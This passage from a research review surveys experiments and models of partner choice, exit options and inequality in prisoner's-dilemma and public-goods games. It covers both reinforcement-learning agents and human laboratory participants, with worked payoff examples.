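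In the experiment by Leung and colleagues, every agent could pick a partner and any other agent could pick it, so a victim could still look for a cooperator on its own turn. The experiment therefore does not show what an agent does if it alone can choose. Leung and colleagues varied what agents knew but never let them refuse a partner, so we cannot tell how much of the exploitation was due to the lack of refusal. A run with the same limited memory and a right to refuse would show this.

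It also does not show cooperative agents turning on their partners, because the agents could choose from the start of training, as in the earlier experiments.

### Moving without knowing what lies ahead

Moving to a new place also means meeting new partners. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) placed Q-learners on a 100-by-100 grid with some empty squares, where they played with their immediate neighbors. Agents could move only to a random empty square next to them, so they did not choose their next neighbors.

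In one version, agents knew only their own payoffs and chose between cooperating, defecting and moving. How easily they could move made little difference, and cooperation never disappeared. In another, an agent could either move or copy the strategy of its most successful neighbor. Cooperation died out at almost all population densities and speeds of movement. It survived best when movement was slow and about 60% of the squares were occupied, which let cooperators form clusters. The agents that moved were mostly defectors, while those that copied their neighbors tended to form the cooperative clusters. When a defector reached a cluster, it earned more than the cooperators around it, and they destroyed the cluster by copying it.

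Mangold and colleagues also let agents stay put and change nothing. Agents that did so surrounded the copiers and shielded them from successful defectors, and cooperation survived in some conditions where it had died out before.

The roving defectors behave much like hit-and-run players, but this is weak evidence that better-informed movers exploit more. The agents in the second version knew more about their current neighbors but no more about the neighbors they would meet after moving. They could also no longer choose cooperation or defection directly, and they made random choices 15% of the time instead of 2%. Any of these differences could have contributed to the collapse of cooperation.

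## What people do in the laboratory when they may leave

A Q-learner starts without expectations about its partners and learns over thousands of episodes which ones to keep. People come to an experiment with expectations about strangers, often have only one game in which to act on them, and may also care what happens to the other person. It therefore matters who uses an exit option and why, as well as whether the option raises cooperation.

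### Who leaves

Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984), in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, predicted that a group whose members could leave would lose more cooperators than defectors, because a cooperator earns less than a defector from the same partner and so has reason to leave sooner. Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea (1994), in *Trust, Social Categories, and Individuals*, give an example in which a player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation, 6 for defecting on a cooperator, −4 for cooperating with a defector, −1 for mutual defection and 0 for staying out. If a partner is 60% likely to cooperate, a cooperator expects to lose 0.4 points by playing, while a defector expects to gain 3.2. A cooperator does better by playing than by staying out only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate, whereas a defector needs only a chance of more than one in seven.

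The 1984 experiment did not support the prediction. Cooperators left no more often than defectors, and there was some evidence that defectors left more. Cooperators expected more of the others to cooperate, but Orbell and colleagues rejected this as the explanation for their staying. Their data suggested instead that cooperators often stayed when leaving would have paid more, for the same ethical or group-minded reasons that had led them to cooperate.

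It is hard to know what people who leave would have done if they had stayed. In the 1984 experiment, people chose between cooperating and defecting before they decided whether to play, so those who planned to leave had no reason to choose honestly. In their 1993 experiment, Orbell and Dawes estimated the intentions of those who stayed out from the behavior of a separate group who had to play. They found that cooperators gained relative to defectors when people could decline to play. Hauk and Nagel describe both methods and object to the second because a person who cooperates when forced to play might defect when free to decline.

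Hauk and Nagel (2000), in *Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, observed these intentions directly. They compared three rules, each with 21 first-year students in Barcelona. Under one rule, a pair played if at least one member chose to enter, so a student who chose to exit might still have to play. Students who played after choosing to exit defected 81% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had chosen to enter. The reluctant cooperators whom Guido and colleagues mention in their survey were therefore a small minority.

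This does not mean that four in five of the people who wanted to leave were defectors by nature. Each pair met for ten rounds, and the students' choices depended on what had just happened between them:

| What happened in the last round | How often the student then chose to exit |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2% |
| The student cooperated and the partner defected | 48% |
| The student defected and the partner cooperated | 49% |
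| Both defected | 68% |

Some of the students who wanted to leave had just been cheated, and they probably defected in return when they had to continue. Students who had cheated a cooperator tried to leave about as often as their victims did, perhaps because they expected retaliation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people leave when they expect the game to go badly than that a certain kind of person leaves.

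In *Entry or Exit?*, Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) tested whether optimism explains who plays, using a two-person game at the University of Nottingham. Each person had 20 tokens and could keep or contribute each one. A kept token was worth 3 points to its owner, while a contributed token gave both people 2 points. Each person got 60 points if neither contributed anything and 80 if both contributed everything.

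Before this game, everyone played a short prisoner's dilemma, which the researchers used to sort them into cooperators (42%) and free-riders (58%). Cooperators expected 48% of the others to cooperate, while free-riders expected 31%, as Orbell and Dawes's theory would predict.

But people did not act on these guesses. Among 246 people who could choose between the game and a fixed payment, willingness to take risks significantly predicted who entered, but being a cooperator or being optimistic did not. When the payment was 61 points, 86% of people entered, and when it was 70, half did. In both cases, those who played contributed 22% of their tokens, the same as people who had to play.

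So freedom to decline doesn't reliably bring cooperators together. The Nottingham result counts against Orbell and Dawes's explanation of their own finding, although the two experiments used different games. It also fits the 1984 study's conclusion that cooperators stayed in the game for reasons other than optimism.

### Choosing a stranger by sight

Cooperators could also find each other if people could tell who cooperates. Myagkov and Orbell tested this in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* with politics students in groups of 14, each split into a blue and a red group of seven who sat in full view of each other. The students first played five games with unknown partners, to measure how often each person cooperated. Then one group picked partners from the other by sight, with no record of past moves, and the groups later swapped roles. Students could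 not refuse to play with someone who picked them, and did not know whether anyone had.

Myagkov and Orbell expected people to do no better than chance at choosing cooperative partners, but the students did worse. In the first study, with 132 students, 23% of the most cooperative students were picked by nobody, compared with 7% of those who had never cooperated. In a second study, with 102 students, the figures were 21% and 8%. When students bid money for partners, they also tended to offer more for defectors. The researchers concluded that defectors were better at seeming trustworthy than other people were at seeing through them.

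The most cooperative group had only 13 students in the first study and 14 in the second, so a few individuals could account for much of the difference. The evidence that people cannot pick out cooperators by sight is stronger than the evidence that they prefer defectors.

The 1994 study by Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea examined whether people use gender to predict who will cooperate and to choose whom to play with. Six people sat around a room, and each made one decision about each of the other five. In one experiment they had to play, and in another either person in a pair could call off the game. Both men and women expected women in general to cooperate more, but they did not use gender to predict what a particular person would do or to decide whether to play with that person. Gender would not have helped them, since men and women cooperated equally often.

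Learners like those Anastassacos and colleagues trained could avoid this problem because they saw every candidate's last move. People who choose by appearance lack such information, so partner choice helps them less until they have played with someone or learned about that person's record.

### When both partners must agree

Hauk and Nagel compared three rules that differed in who could prevent a game. In one treatment, everyone had to play. In another, one person's decision to enter was enough to start a game. In the last, both had to enter, as in most friendships and business relationships. The data for forced play and mutual consent came from earlier sessions run by Hauk (1999). Each student played the same six partners at once in ten sets of ten rounds, and the partners had new identity numbers in each set. Mutual cooperation paid 5 points, defecting on a cooperator 7, cooperating with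 a defector −6 and mutual defection −1. If no game took place, both got 0.

| Rule | Cooperated | Defected | No game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must play | 36% | 64% | – |
| One person's entry is enough | 38% | 26% | 36% |
| Both must enter | 25% | 20% | 54% |

The figures are shares of all possible moves, including those in games that did not take place. Both kinds of choice reduced defection, but the right to refuse also reduced cooperation. Among games that took place, cooperation was higher under both voluntary rules than under forced play.

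The three rules also differed in how well students learned to cooperate. Cooperation rose from 28% in the first five repetitions to 43% in the last five when everyone had to play, and from 32% to 45% when one partner's choice to enter was enough. When both had to choose to enter, it stayed at about 25%. Hauk and Nagel suggest that if one partner refuses to play, the other cannot show good intentions.

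Their game theory also explains how one-sided entry can support cooperation even when everyone knows when the game will end. Suppose two students plan to cooperate for seven rounds and then stay out for the last three. Cheating in round seven gains 2 points, but the victim can then keep the game going and defect in the last three rounds. The cheater gets −1 instead of 0 in each of those rounds and loses 3 points in total. If both students must enter, the cheater can avoid this punishment by staying out, so the theory predicts that nobody plays.

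One-sided entry therefore works partly because neither partner can leave, so each can retaliate against the other and neither has an advantage. In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, by contrast, only one side could replace its partner, and it often used that power to exploit the other.

These results come from only three sessions per rule. The difference in cooperation between the two voluntary rules is just significant at the 5% level, but the difference between forced play and mutual consent is not. The results may also depend on the payoffs. Hauk found that when mutual defection brings a loss, people cooperate to avoid it, but when it brings a small gain, they keep defecting. In the 5-3-1-0 game, mutual defection gives each player 1 point, so the same rules might produce less cooperation.

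### More cooperation without higher earnings

*Unlocking the Doors of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Boone and Macy, 1999) explains that standard game theory predicts an exit will reduce cooperation because it makes partners less dependent on each other. Nosenzo and Tufano found the opposite in one version of their game, in which 68 people chose how much to contribute, learned their partner's contribution, and could then stay or withdraw. If either partner withdrew, both got 61 points instead of the result of the game.

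When people could withdraw, they contributed 47% of their tokens on average, compared with 22% when nobody could. The share who contributed nothing fell from 43% to 25%. If everyone cared only about money, theory predicts that nobody would contribute more than two or three of the 20 tokens, but the average was about nine.

People seem to have contributed more because they expected low contributors to lose their partners. Among those who had contributed more than their partner, 80% withdrew, while 90% of the others stayed. Withdrawing could reduce both people's earnings. If one person contributed 10 tokens and the partner 8, staying would have earned them 66 and 72 points respectively. If the first person withdrew, they would lose 5 points and the partner would lose 11.

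The exit may also have made contributing almost risk-free, since someone who contributed everything and met a free-rider could still withdraw and get 61 points. Nosenzo and Tufano recognize this but think discipline mattered more. An exit that ended the game without returning the contribution would separate the two explanations. It would also be closer to real partnerships, where victims usually cannot recover their losses.

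Higher contributions did not raise overall earnings, because at least one person withdrew in 76% of pairs. The eight pairs that stayed together averaged 76.4 points each, but the average across everyone was 64.6 points with the exit and 64.5 without it. Nosenzo and Tufano caution that this comparison depends on the size of the fixed payment and on people playing only once. If a pair played for many rounds, the threat of leaving might keep contributions high without anyone actually leaving.

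In *Decision making in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2018), Haesevoets, Bostyn and colleagues had the same people play similar games with and without an exit, so the comparison depends less on who took part. The two players' combined earnings were generally lower with the exit, but the result depended on the payoffs, including how much was at stake and how far the players' interests conflicted. They note that earlier researchers largely agreed that exit benefits cooperation but had seldom studied welfare.

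The payoffs in Hauk and Nagel's game help explain how both can be true. Two cooperators earn 10 points between them, a cooperator and a defector earn 1, and two defectors lose 2. If either player prevents the game, they earn 0 in total. An exit raises total earnings only when it separates two defectors. When it separates a cooperator from a defector, it protects the cooperator but lowers their total by 1 point, and when it separates two cooperators, it lowers their total by 10. When cooperators stay out as often as defectors, as they did in Nottingham, no welfare gain like the one Orbell and Dawes found offsets the lost partnerships.

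### Leaving because the partner might leave

People can also lose money by leaving partners who would have stayed. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017), in *Better stuck together or free to go?*, studied this with 316 people in Jena, nearly all students. Each person had three partners in succession over 32 rounds. In every round, people decided whether to join a shared project or work alone, and then how much effort to make, from 0 to 10 units. Effort was expensive, and more of it made success more likely but never certain. A person whose shared project failed could not tell whether the partner had been lazy or unlucky.

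The researchers made leaving more or less attractive by changing how well people could do alone. In one version people could not leave, and in another solo projects always failed. In the others, a person working alone got a bonus equivalent to 0, 2 or 4 free units of effort. The table gives earnings in experimental units worth €0.50 each.

| Working alone | Rounds in which both shared the project | Average earnings per round |
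|---|---|---|
| Impossible | All | 7.9 |
| Possible, but always fails | 98% | 7.9 |
| No bonus | 87% | 7.4 |
| Bonus of 2 | 63% | 7.1 |
| Bonus of 4 | 30% | 7.2 |

Earnings fell as leaving became easier, even though the bonus added to what people had. The drop was statistically significant for the two versions with a bonus. Pairs that shared a project earned about 8 units each in every version, so an easier exit did not make the surviving partnerships better. People who remained in the shared project when their partner had left earned only 2.7 to 4.0 units in a round.

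At the highest bonus, 4, some of the loss came instead from people choosing their effort badly after they left. By the experiment's formula, someone working alone with that bonus could expect about 8.5 units at the best level of effort, slightly more than people earned together, so leaving was not obviously a mistake. Those who worked alone earned 7.4.

Most people who left thought their partner was working hard enough. Forty-nine of the 61 departures at a bonus of 4 came from people who expected to do better by staying if their partner also stayed. They left because they underestimated the chance that their partner would stay. On average, people who left rated that chance about 20 percentage points too low, and 29 points too low at the highest bonus.

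According to the analysis by Gaudeul and colleagues, a person who cares only about expected earnings should stay if the partner's likely effort, multiplied by the chance that the partner stays, exceeds the bonus. If a partner is expected to contribute 6 units and the bonus is 4, that chance must be above two thirds. A person who thinks the chance is 60% when it is really 85% will therefore leave, and the partner, now alone, may well follow. At the highest bonus, people followed a departing partner 37% of the time, compared with 9% when solo projects always failed.

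Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as an exaggerated fear of being left alone. Their regressions show that the fear worked through expected earnings. Expecting the partner to leave had no additional effect once they accounted for what people expected to earn by staying. So the "fear" was mostly a mistaken forecast, and there is no clear evidence of a separate dread of rejection.

Other motives also influenced whether people left. People were more likely to leave if they thought they were working harder than their partner. They were also more likely to leave after the shared project had failed, even when the researchers accounted for what the failure had taught people about their partner. They may have meant leaving after a failure as punishment, but partners who had been left did not work harder when the pair got back together. Because failure was partly luck, some of the partners punished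 this way must have done nothing wrong.

### Moving away from bad neighbors

The evidence for exit is more favorable when people can find new partners. *Sustained cooperation by running away from bad behavior* (Efferson, Roca and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in Zurich that placed 31 or 35 people on a 12-by-12 grid for 100 rounds. Each round, players could ask to move to an empty square and then either kept 20 points or contributed them. The experimenters doubled each contribution and divided it equally among the contributor and the people on the eight surrounding squares. Players knew their own earnings and how many neighbors they had, but they could not identify anyone or see how people elsewhere had behaved.

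In every round, a control group of the same size occupied the same squares as the first group, but the experimenters assigned people to those squares at random. The two groups therefore had the same pattern of neighborhoods and differed only in whether people chose their locations.

When participants could move freely, cooperation held steady at around 40% from about round 10 to round 90, and it was significantly lower in the control group. Free movement also removed the penalty for cooperating. In the last 50 rounds, cooperators and defectors who could move freely each averaged about 1.37 times the 20 points they started each round with. In the control group, defectors averaged 1.21 times that amount and cooperators 0.93, so cooperators would have done better alone.

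Cooperators and defectors moved about equally often, in 32% and 30% of rounds. People who cooperated had often just left a neighborhood with few cooperators, and they tended to stay where there were many. Defectors' moves, however, were unrelated to how cooperative their neighbors had been. Defectors tended to leave small neighborhoods, which were slightly more cooperative than large ones, so they may have moved away from cooperators by accident.

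Moving also kept some people cooperative who would otherwise have started to defect. People who had just cooperated and asked to move said they would cooperate again 78% of the time if they got the new square, but only 48% of the time if they had to stay. Those who had just defected answered almost the same way in both cases.

The payoffs made cooperation easier in small neighborhoods. A person with one neighbor got the whole contribution back, because half of the doubled amount returned to the contributor, so cooperating cost nothing. With eight neighbors, less than a quarter of the doubled amount came back. Efferson and colleagues measured this effect separately and found it about the same in both groups. The groups differed in the extent to which cooperators ended up next to other cooperators.

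The control group's members got new partners in every round, as in Leung and Turrini's control for their learners, so the results do not show that people would do worse with permanent neighbors. The experiment also had only two sessions of each kind, and moving was free.

Leaving a neighborhood is a crude form of exit, since a person who wants to get away from one defector also has to leave the cooperators nearby. Efferson and colleagues contrast it with experiments by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) and by Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in which people could cut ties with particular partners and form new ones. Choosing one's ties could also support cooperation in those experiments, but the participants had considerable reliable information about other people's past behavior, while cooperators in Zurich found each other without it.

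Efferson and colleagues also report a 2014 experiment by Bednarik, Fehl and Semmann, in which making it more expensive to switch partners reduced switching but not cooperation. In Jena, too, higher barriers to exit kept more pairs together without changing how well they cooperated. If the threat to leave is enough to discourage defection, making exit somewhat harder may preserve good partnerships without weakening that threat.

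### People compared with reinforcement learners

People and reinforcement learners both tend to leave defectors and stay with cooperators. In Hauk and Nagel's experiment, students almost never left after mutual cooperation and often left after a defection. This only loosely resembles Out-for-Tat, since about half of the students who had been cheated chose to enter again. Some may have wanted to give the partner another chance, and others to retaliate.

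People also left when a learning program would have had reason to stay. In Nottingham, they paid to punish partners who had contributed slightly less than they had. A program that learns only from its own reward would have no reason to do this in a game it plays once. In Jena, people left because they wrongly expected their partners to leave. A learning program can misjudge a partner too, but it usually has many more rounds to correct the mistake.

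Orbell and colleagues found in 1984 that cooperators may also stay when leaving would earn them more. If conscience keeps some people with their partners, experiments on people probably understate how readily an agent that values only its own reward would leave.

Laboratory conditions limit how far these results apply elsewhere. The stakes were low, with average earnings of about £9 for an hour in Nottingham and €15 for an hour and a half in Jena. The researchers in the 1994 study paid people $20 to fill in a questionnaire and then asked them to risk it, but acknowledged that people would be more afraid of losing their own money. Someone who leaves a job or a marriage can lose an income or a home, and might put up with more before going.

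Most participants were students, who may have less experience of long partnerships than older people. The games were also short. Hauk and Nagel's students knew that each partnership would last ten rounds, and by the last round only about 6% of their possible moves were cooperative, whichever rules they played under. Partners who expect to work together for years may be slower to leave, and have more to lose if they do.

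Leaving usually meant taking a fixed payment or working alone. In Zurich, people who moved got new partners, but they knew nothing about them in advance, and a contribution was worth the same whoever made it. Their behavior is therefore evidence of how people escape partners they distrust, but only weak evidence of whether they would leave a reliable partner for a more valuable one.

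## When some partners are worth less than others

Outside the laboratory, partners differ in what they can offer, so a strong partner may want to leave a weak one even if the weak one has always cooperated. Most experiments on partner choice cannot show whether this happens, because they make everyone's cooperation equally valuable.

### Choosing partners by what they can contribute

In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) gave people partners of unequal value. Their 336 participants played online in groups of eight for 24 rounds. In each round, each person received either 75 or 25 units and chose how much to put into a pot shared with one partner. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by the contributor's productivity factor, either 1.7 or 1.3, and split the pot equally. A contributed unit returned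 at most 0.85 units to the person who gave it, so a person always earned the most in a single round by keeping everything, although a pair earned the most when both contributed everything.

Each group had two people with the high value on both measures (the top type), two with the low value on both (the bottom type), and two of each mixed type. In 21 groups, the experimenters assigned partners so that everyone played with each type equally often. In the other 21, people ranked the four types before every round, and a computer matched them with the best-ranked partner who also wanted them. People knew their partner's type, but not who the partner was or how that person had played with others.

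The top type received 65.1% of all first choices. Top types mostly chose each other and stayed together for 9.7 rounds in a row on average, while pairs of a top and a bottom type lasted 1.4 rounds. Bottom types ended up with each other in two thirds of their rounds, although they ranked their own type first only 17.3% of the time.

| | Top type | Bottom type |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a partner of the same type, when people chose | 73% | 66.9% |
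| Share of their units that partners contributed, when people chose | 70.8% | 50.8% |
| Share of all earnings from the pots, assigned partners | 33.6% | 20.2% |
| Share of all earnings from the pots, chosen partners | 51.8% | 9.0% |
| Total units earned, chosen compared with assigned partners | 327 more | 142 fewer |

Choosing partners kept contributions steadier over time. It mainly changed how earnings were distributed, and did not credibly change the total. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was 0.25 for the units people started with, 0.24 for earnings with assigned partners, and 0.44 for earnings with chosen partners.

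Bottom types therefore lost out both because their partners had less to give and because those partners gave a smaller share of it. People who got their first choice of partner type contributed about 14 percentage points more than people who did not.

Over time, the other three types increasingly ranked their own type first, perhaps to avoid rejection. This preference developed after the top types had withdrawn, but an observer who saw only the later rounds might conclude that people simply like partners similar to themselves.

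The separation was weaker in the five groups recruited through the online platform Prolific than in the 16 from Leiden University. The stakes were also low, as people earned an average of €0.96 from their decisions on top of a fixed €8.15. More importantly, a bottom type who always contributed everything had no way to show this to the next partner. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people prefer valuable categories of partner, but only indirect evidence that they leave a proven cooperator.

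A good record might not have helped the bottom types much. A bottom type who contributed all 25 units added 16.25 units to a partner's earnings, while a top type who contributed everything added 63.75. A top type could therefore match the most generous bottom type by contributing about a quarter of its units.

### Four players who all cooperate

Under the same rules, players can be abandoned even when nobody defects. In a simple example, A and B are top types, C and D are bottom types, and all four always contribute everything. At first, A has to play with C and B with D. Each pair produces 75 × 1.7 + 25 × 1.3 = 160 units and splits them equally. Once all four can choose their partners, A and B choose each other and produce 255 units, leaving C and D to produce 65 together.

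| | A and B, each | C and D, each | Total | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 75 | 25 | 200 | 0% |
| Mixed pairs, everyone contributes | 80 | 80 | 320 | 100% |
| Free choice, everyone contributes | 127.5 | 32.5 | 320 | 100% |

Free partner choice moves 47.5 units a round from each weak player to a strong one, without changing the cooperation rate or the total payoff. Requiring consent does not help the weak players, C and D, because A and B both agree to play each other and neither needs permission to stop playing with C or D.

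C cannot keep A by tolerating exploitation. Even if C contributed everything and A contributed nothing, A would get 91.25 units, less than the 127.5 available with B. C could pay A to stay, but A would need another 47.5 units, which would leave C with 32.5, the same as with D. The weak players therefore do no better by keeping their strong partners than by losing them.

### When people can see who cooperates

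Melamed, Simpson and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, placed 1,080 people in 40 networks, where each person started with about four partners. In every round, people decided how much to give, and each of their partners received the benefit. Every three rounds, they could cut one link without the partner's consent and propose a new one, which formed only if the other person accepted. They could see both each candidate's wealth and how much that person had given in the previous round.

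In some networks, a gift from a richer person was worth more to the recipient. People there gave more to their rich partners, and when they looked for new partners, wealth mattered about twice as much as it did in other networks. But people cut links mainly because a partner had given little, and among partners who had given equally, they were more likely to drop the richer one. So people passed over poor candidates when choosing new partners, but they generally did not leave poor cooperators for being poor.

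Over the whole experiment, 15.5% of participants still lost all their links. The risk was highest in networks where people started with unequal wealth and rich partners were worth more, even when Melamed and colleagues accounted for how much each person had given. These networks also became somewhat more unequal, but making rich partners more valuable had only a small, marginally significant effect on inequality.

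The two experiments probably had different results because partnerships ended differently. In the experiment by Stallen and colleagues, people chose partners every round, so a weak partner had to win the place again each time. In the networks, a link lasted until somebody cut it, which protected a weak cooperator until a partner left for some other reason.

Participants in the networks also had to give the same amount to each partner. Melamed and colleagues expect that this reduced the effects of wealth, because nobody could favor a rich partner over a poor one.

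### Leaving the group altogether

A strong member of a group may be able to leave without finding a better partner. In *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020), 50 groups of four faced a problem that they could solve together or alone. In each round, members lost any units they had kept unless a shared or private solution protected them. If the group paid 180 units into a public pool, everyone was safe, including members who had paid nothing. Members could also buy a private solution that protected only themselves.

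The researchers changed the price of the private solution every ten rounds. The price was 75, 65, 55 or 45 units, and in one block the private solution was not available. In half of the groups, each of the four members received 90 units a round. In the other half, two members received 120 units each and two received 60.

When the pool was the only solution, 78% of groups filled it, with little difference between equal and unequal groups. As the private solution became cheaper, groups filled the pool less often. At a price of 45, which equals an equal share of the pool, none of the equal groups filled it and 93% of their members solved the problem alone.

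In the unequal groups, the richer members often contributed nothing to the pool. Poorer members contributed a larger share of their resources than anyone else, but they had only 120 units between them and could not fill the pool alone. They were therefore the most likely to lose everything. The gap in earnings between richer and poorer members widened as the private solution became cheaper.

This is partly because a richer member who cares only about their own earnings will pay no more into the pool than the private solution costs. The table shows the best outcome poorer members could get under that limit.

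| Price of a private solution | Most that each richer member would pay into the pool | Least that each poorer member must add | Most that each poorer member could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not available | 90, which fills the pool | 0 | 60 |
| 75 | 75 | 15 | 45 |
| 65 | 65 | 25 | 35 |
| 55 | 55 | 35 | 25 |
| 45 | 45 | 45 | 15 |

Each one-unit cut in the price of going alone lowers the poorer members' best outcome by one unit, even if the richer members never go alone. In Emerson's terms, the poorer members lose power over the richer ones, who need the pool less as their alternative improves.

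The richer members also seem to have used the private solution as a threat. At prices of 75 and 65, only they could afford it. They tended to withdraw from the pool when poorer members contributed less, and the poorer members responded by contributing more. Gross and colleagues suggest that the private solution worked partly as a "coercion device".

At a price of 45, every member could afford the private solution. But only 55% of the members of unequal groups bought it, and groups filled the pool 26% of the time, so at least 19% of members had no protection. Many of them were probably poorer members who had kept paying into the pool, hoping the others would too.

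Not every richer member left. Richer members who gave more to a stranger in a separate task also contributed more to the pool, which raised the earnings of the poorer members of their groups. How well the poorer members did therefore depended on which richer people were in their group.

### What people do when they can set the rules

Gross and colleagues also let each group vote on whether to hand its decision to an outsider. In unequal groups, 51% of the poorer members voted in favor, compared with 37% of the richer ones. The 61 outsiders would have used the public pool more often and narrowed the gap in earnings, so the difference in support matched each side's interests.

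In *Decision-makers self-servingly navigate the equality-efficiency trade-off of free partner choice*, Snijder, Stallen and Gross (2024) studied this conflict with 500 people. They assigned each of 400 participants one of the four types from the earlier experiment and asked how much they would contribute to a partner of each type. The other 100 had no type, so the outcome did not affect their pay.

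When people could choose their partners, they again ranked the top type first in 80% of cases. In a simulation of the matching, 88% of pairs joined two people of the same type, and the Gini coefficient rose from 0.25 to 0.30. People planned to contribute 49% of their units to a top type and 41% to a bottom type.

Snijder and colleagues knew what people would contribute in every possible pair, so they could calculate the effects of different pairing rules. In a population with only top and bottom types, forcing top types to pair with bottom types reduced the Gini coefficient to 0.14. Pairing people of the same type produced the largest total, but the top types got 78% of it.

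Participants then paired people up themselves, knowing there was an even chance that their pairings would replace the ones people had chosen. Among participants who had decided to have top and bottom types, those with no stake and those who were bottom types mostly paired top with bottom. Top types were more likely to pair top with top. They earned about 22 units more in such a pair than in a mixed one, while bottom types earned about 15 more in a mixed pair. The top types' pairings produced 50% more inequality than the most equal arrangement would have.

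Equality also paid the bottom types more, so their choices are not evidence that they cared more about fairness. The people with no stake are more informative, and they were not consistently egalitarian. They thought a top type should contribute less to a bottom type than to another top type. They also gave the top type more than half of a shared pot, although the researchers had assigned the types at random.

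Generous people did not choose weaker partners either. Those who gave more to a stranger in a separate task contributed more to the pot but ranked the top type first as often as others. They were more likely to mix the types when they decided for everyone. Perhaps people will accept a rule that costs them something only if it also binds others.

Participants made each of these decisions once, in a fixed order. In a longer game, people who had to play with weak partners might resent the rule and contribute less.

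### The few models with unequal partners

Few evolutionary or reinforcement-learning models include both unequal partners and partner choice. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Avoiding the bullies* that earlier models of cooperation did not include both power inequality and partner choice. A few models come close, but none seems to have reinforcement learners that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, differ in how much their cooperation is worth, and can leave one cooperator for a better one.

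Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, simulated a population of 500 in which some individuals produced 2 units and others 1. When two of them met, one proposed how to divide what they would produce together, and the other could refuse and look for another partner. Successful individuals passed on their offers and demands. When finding a new partner was easy, an individual who produced 2 units and was paired with one who produced 1 ended up with two thirds of the total, whoever made the proposal.

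Two strong individuals produce 4 units and get 2 each, so a strong one will not accept less than 2 from a weak partner. Two weak ones get 1 each, so a weak one will not accept less than 1. In a mixed pair, both are satisfied only when the weak partner gets 1 unit. Partner choice therefore limited what weak individuals could earn, but it also protected them from getting less than 1. When finding a partner took a long time, whoever proposed the division kept most of what the pair produced. Individuals in the model could not defect once they had agreed, so it addresses the terms of cooperation, not whether cooperation survives.

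In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020), learners with different amounts of a resource had to form a team with enough of it to earn a reward, and agree on how to share the reward. Here too, agreements were binding. The learners' shares came close to the Shapley value, which measures how often a team needs a particular member to succeed. Suppose two parties have 49 seats each in a parliament of 100, a third has 2, and a government needs 50. Any two parties can govern together, so the Shapley value gives all three equal shares. A member that no team needs gets nothing. A partner with little to contribute can therefore have considerable power if others cannot easily do without it.

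Foley and colleagues found that partner choice can reduce inequality. Their 20 reinforcement learners competed over a resource and could either fight for it or give way. The higher-ranked agent won every fight. When agents met at random and winning a fight brought a large reward, the higher-ranked half always fought and the lower-ranked half always gave way. When agents could choose whom to visit, they learned to avoid the strongest ones, and low-ranked agents earned more because they received more visitors. When earnings determined rank, aggressive agents lost visitors and then rank, and in the long run everyone earned about the same.

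In this model, a high rank let an agent take more from its partner, so others avoided it. In the experiment by Stallen and colleagues, however, a strong person could give more, so others sought them out. Neither study included a partner that could do both. Such a partner would attract and repel others at the same time.

Learners can also misjudge what a partner is worth. Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, trained agents that needed a partner to row a boat across a river. During training, a partner's color was often a clue to whether it would row properly. The researchers then tested the agents with new partners whose color was unrelated to how they rowed. Agents trained where color had been a good clue still chose by color, so they passed over cooperators of the color they had learned to avoid. Even agents with a memory did this,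 though they relied on color somewhat less by the last of eight races. In this game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, two partners who cooperate have no reason to defect.

A partner can also lose value after a partnership has begun, for example through injury. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, modeled whether helping such a partner is worthwhile. Suppose a partnership earns each side 2 points a round and should last five more rounds, so it is worth 10 points to each. One partner now has a 20% risk of dropping out, which the other can remove by helping. Helping is worth 2 points to the helper if the partner can't be replaced, 1 point if there is an even chance of finding an equally good replacement, and nothing if finding one is certain.

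This applies to help that nobody sees. If others would stop cooperating with someone who refused to help, helping in public can benefit the helper even when partners are easy to replace. Barclay concludes that partner choice usually increases cooperation that others can observe and reduces cooperation that they cannot. A population with free partner choice may therefore have high cooperation rates even though partners would do little for each other in a crisis.

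### Whether it is efficient to prefer better partners

The strong players' choice can be defended. A productive person who wants a productive partner has not defected on anybody. In the four-player example, C and D end up with 32.5 units each, which is what their own contributions produce, so A and B could say they have only stopped subsidizing them. Like-with-like pairs also produced the most in the calculations by Snijder and colleagues.

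However, pairing strong people together does not by itself make anyone more productive in these games. Each contributed unit grows by the contributor's own factor whoever the partner is, so the total in the four-player example stays at 320. Pairs of like types produced more in the calculations because people said they would contribute more to partners of their own type. The gain therefore came from how people chose to treat weaker partners. When Stallen and colleagues observed actual play, partner choice had no credible effect on total earnings.

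Leaving can also be wasteful. In the unequal groups of Gross and colleagues, a group that filled the pool kept 180 of its 360 units. If the two richer members instead bought private solutions at 75 units each, they kept 45 each, and the poorer members could not fill the pool and lost everything, so the group kept at most 90. The richer members also did worse than they would have with equal payments into the pool, which would have left them 75 each.

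When Snijder and colleagues asked people about their motives, selfish people were more likely to say they had aimed for efficiency. This is a reason to check whether the total really rises, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Whether total output rises when strong players leave weak partners for each other depends on how the partners' abilities combine. Suppose that a pair's output is the product of its members' productivities, which are 2 for strong players and 1 for weak ones. Two mixed pairs then produce 2 units each, or 4 in total, while a strong pair and a weak pair produce 4 + 1 = 5. With equal splits, each strong player gains 1 unit by leaving and each weak player loses half a unit, so the strong could compensate the weak in full and still be better off. When outputs simply add up, as in the four-player example, the strong gain exactly what the weak lose, so full compensation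 would leave them no reason to leave.

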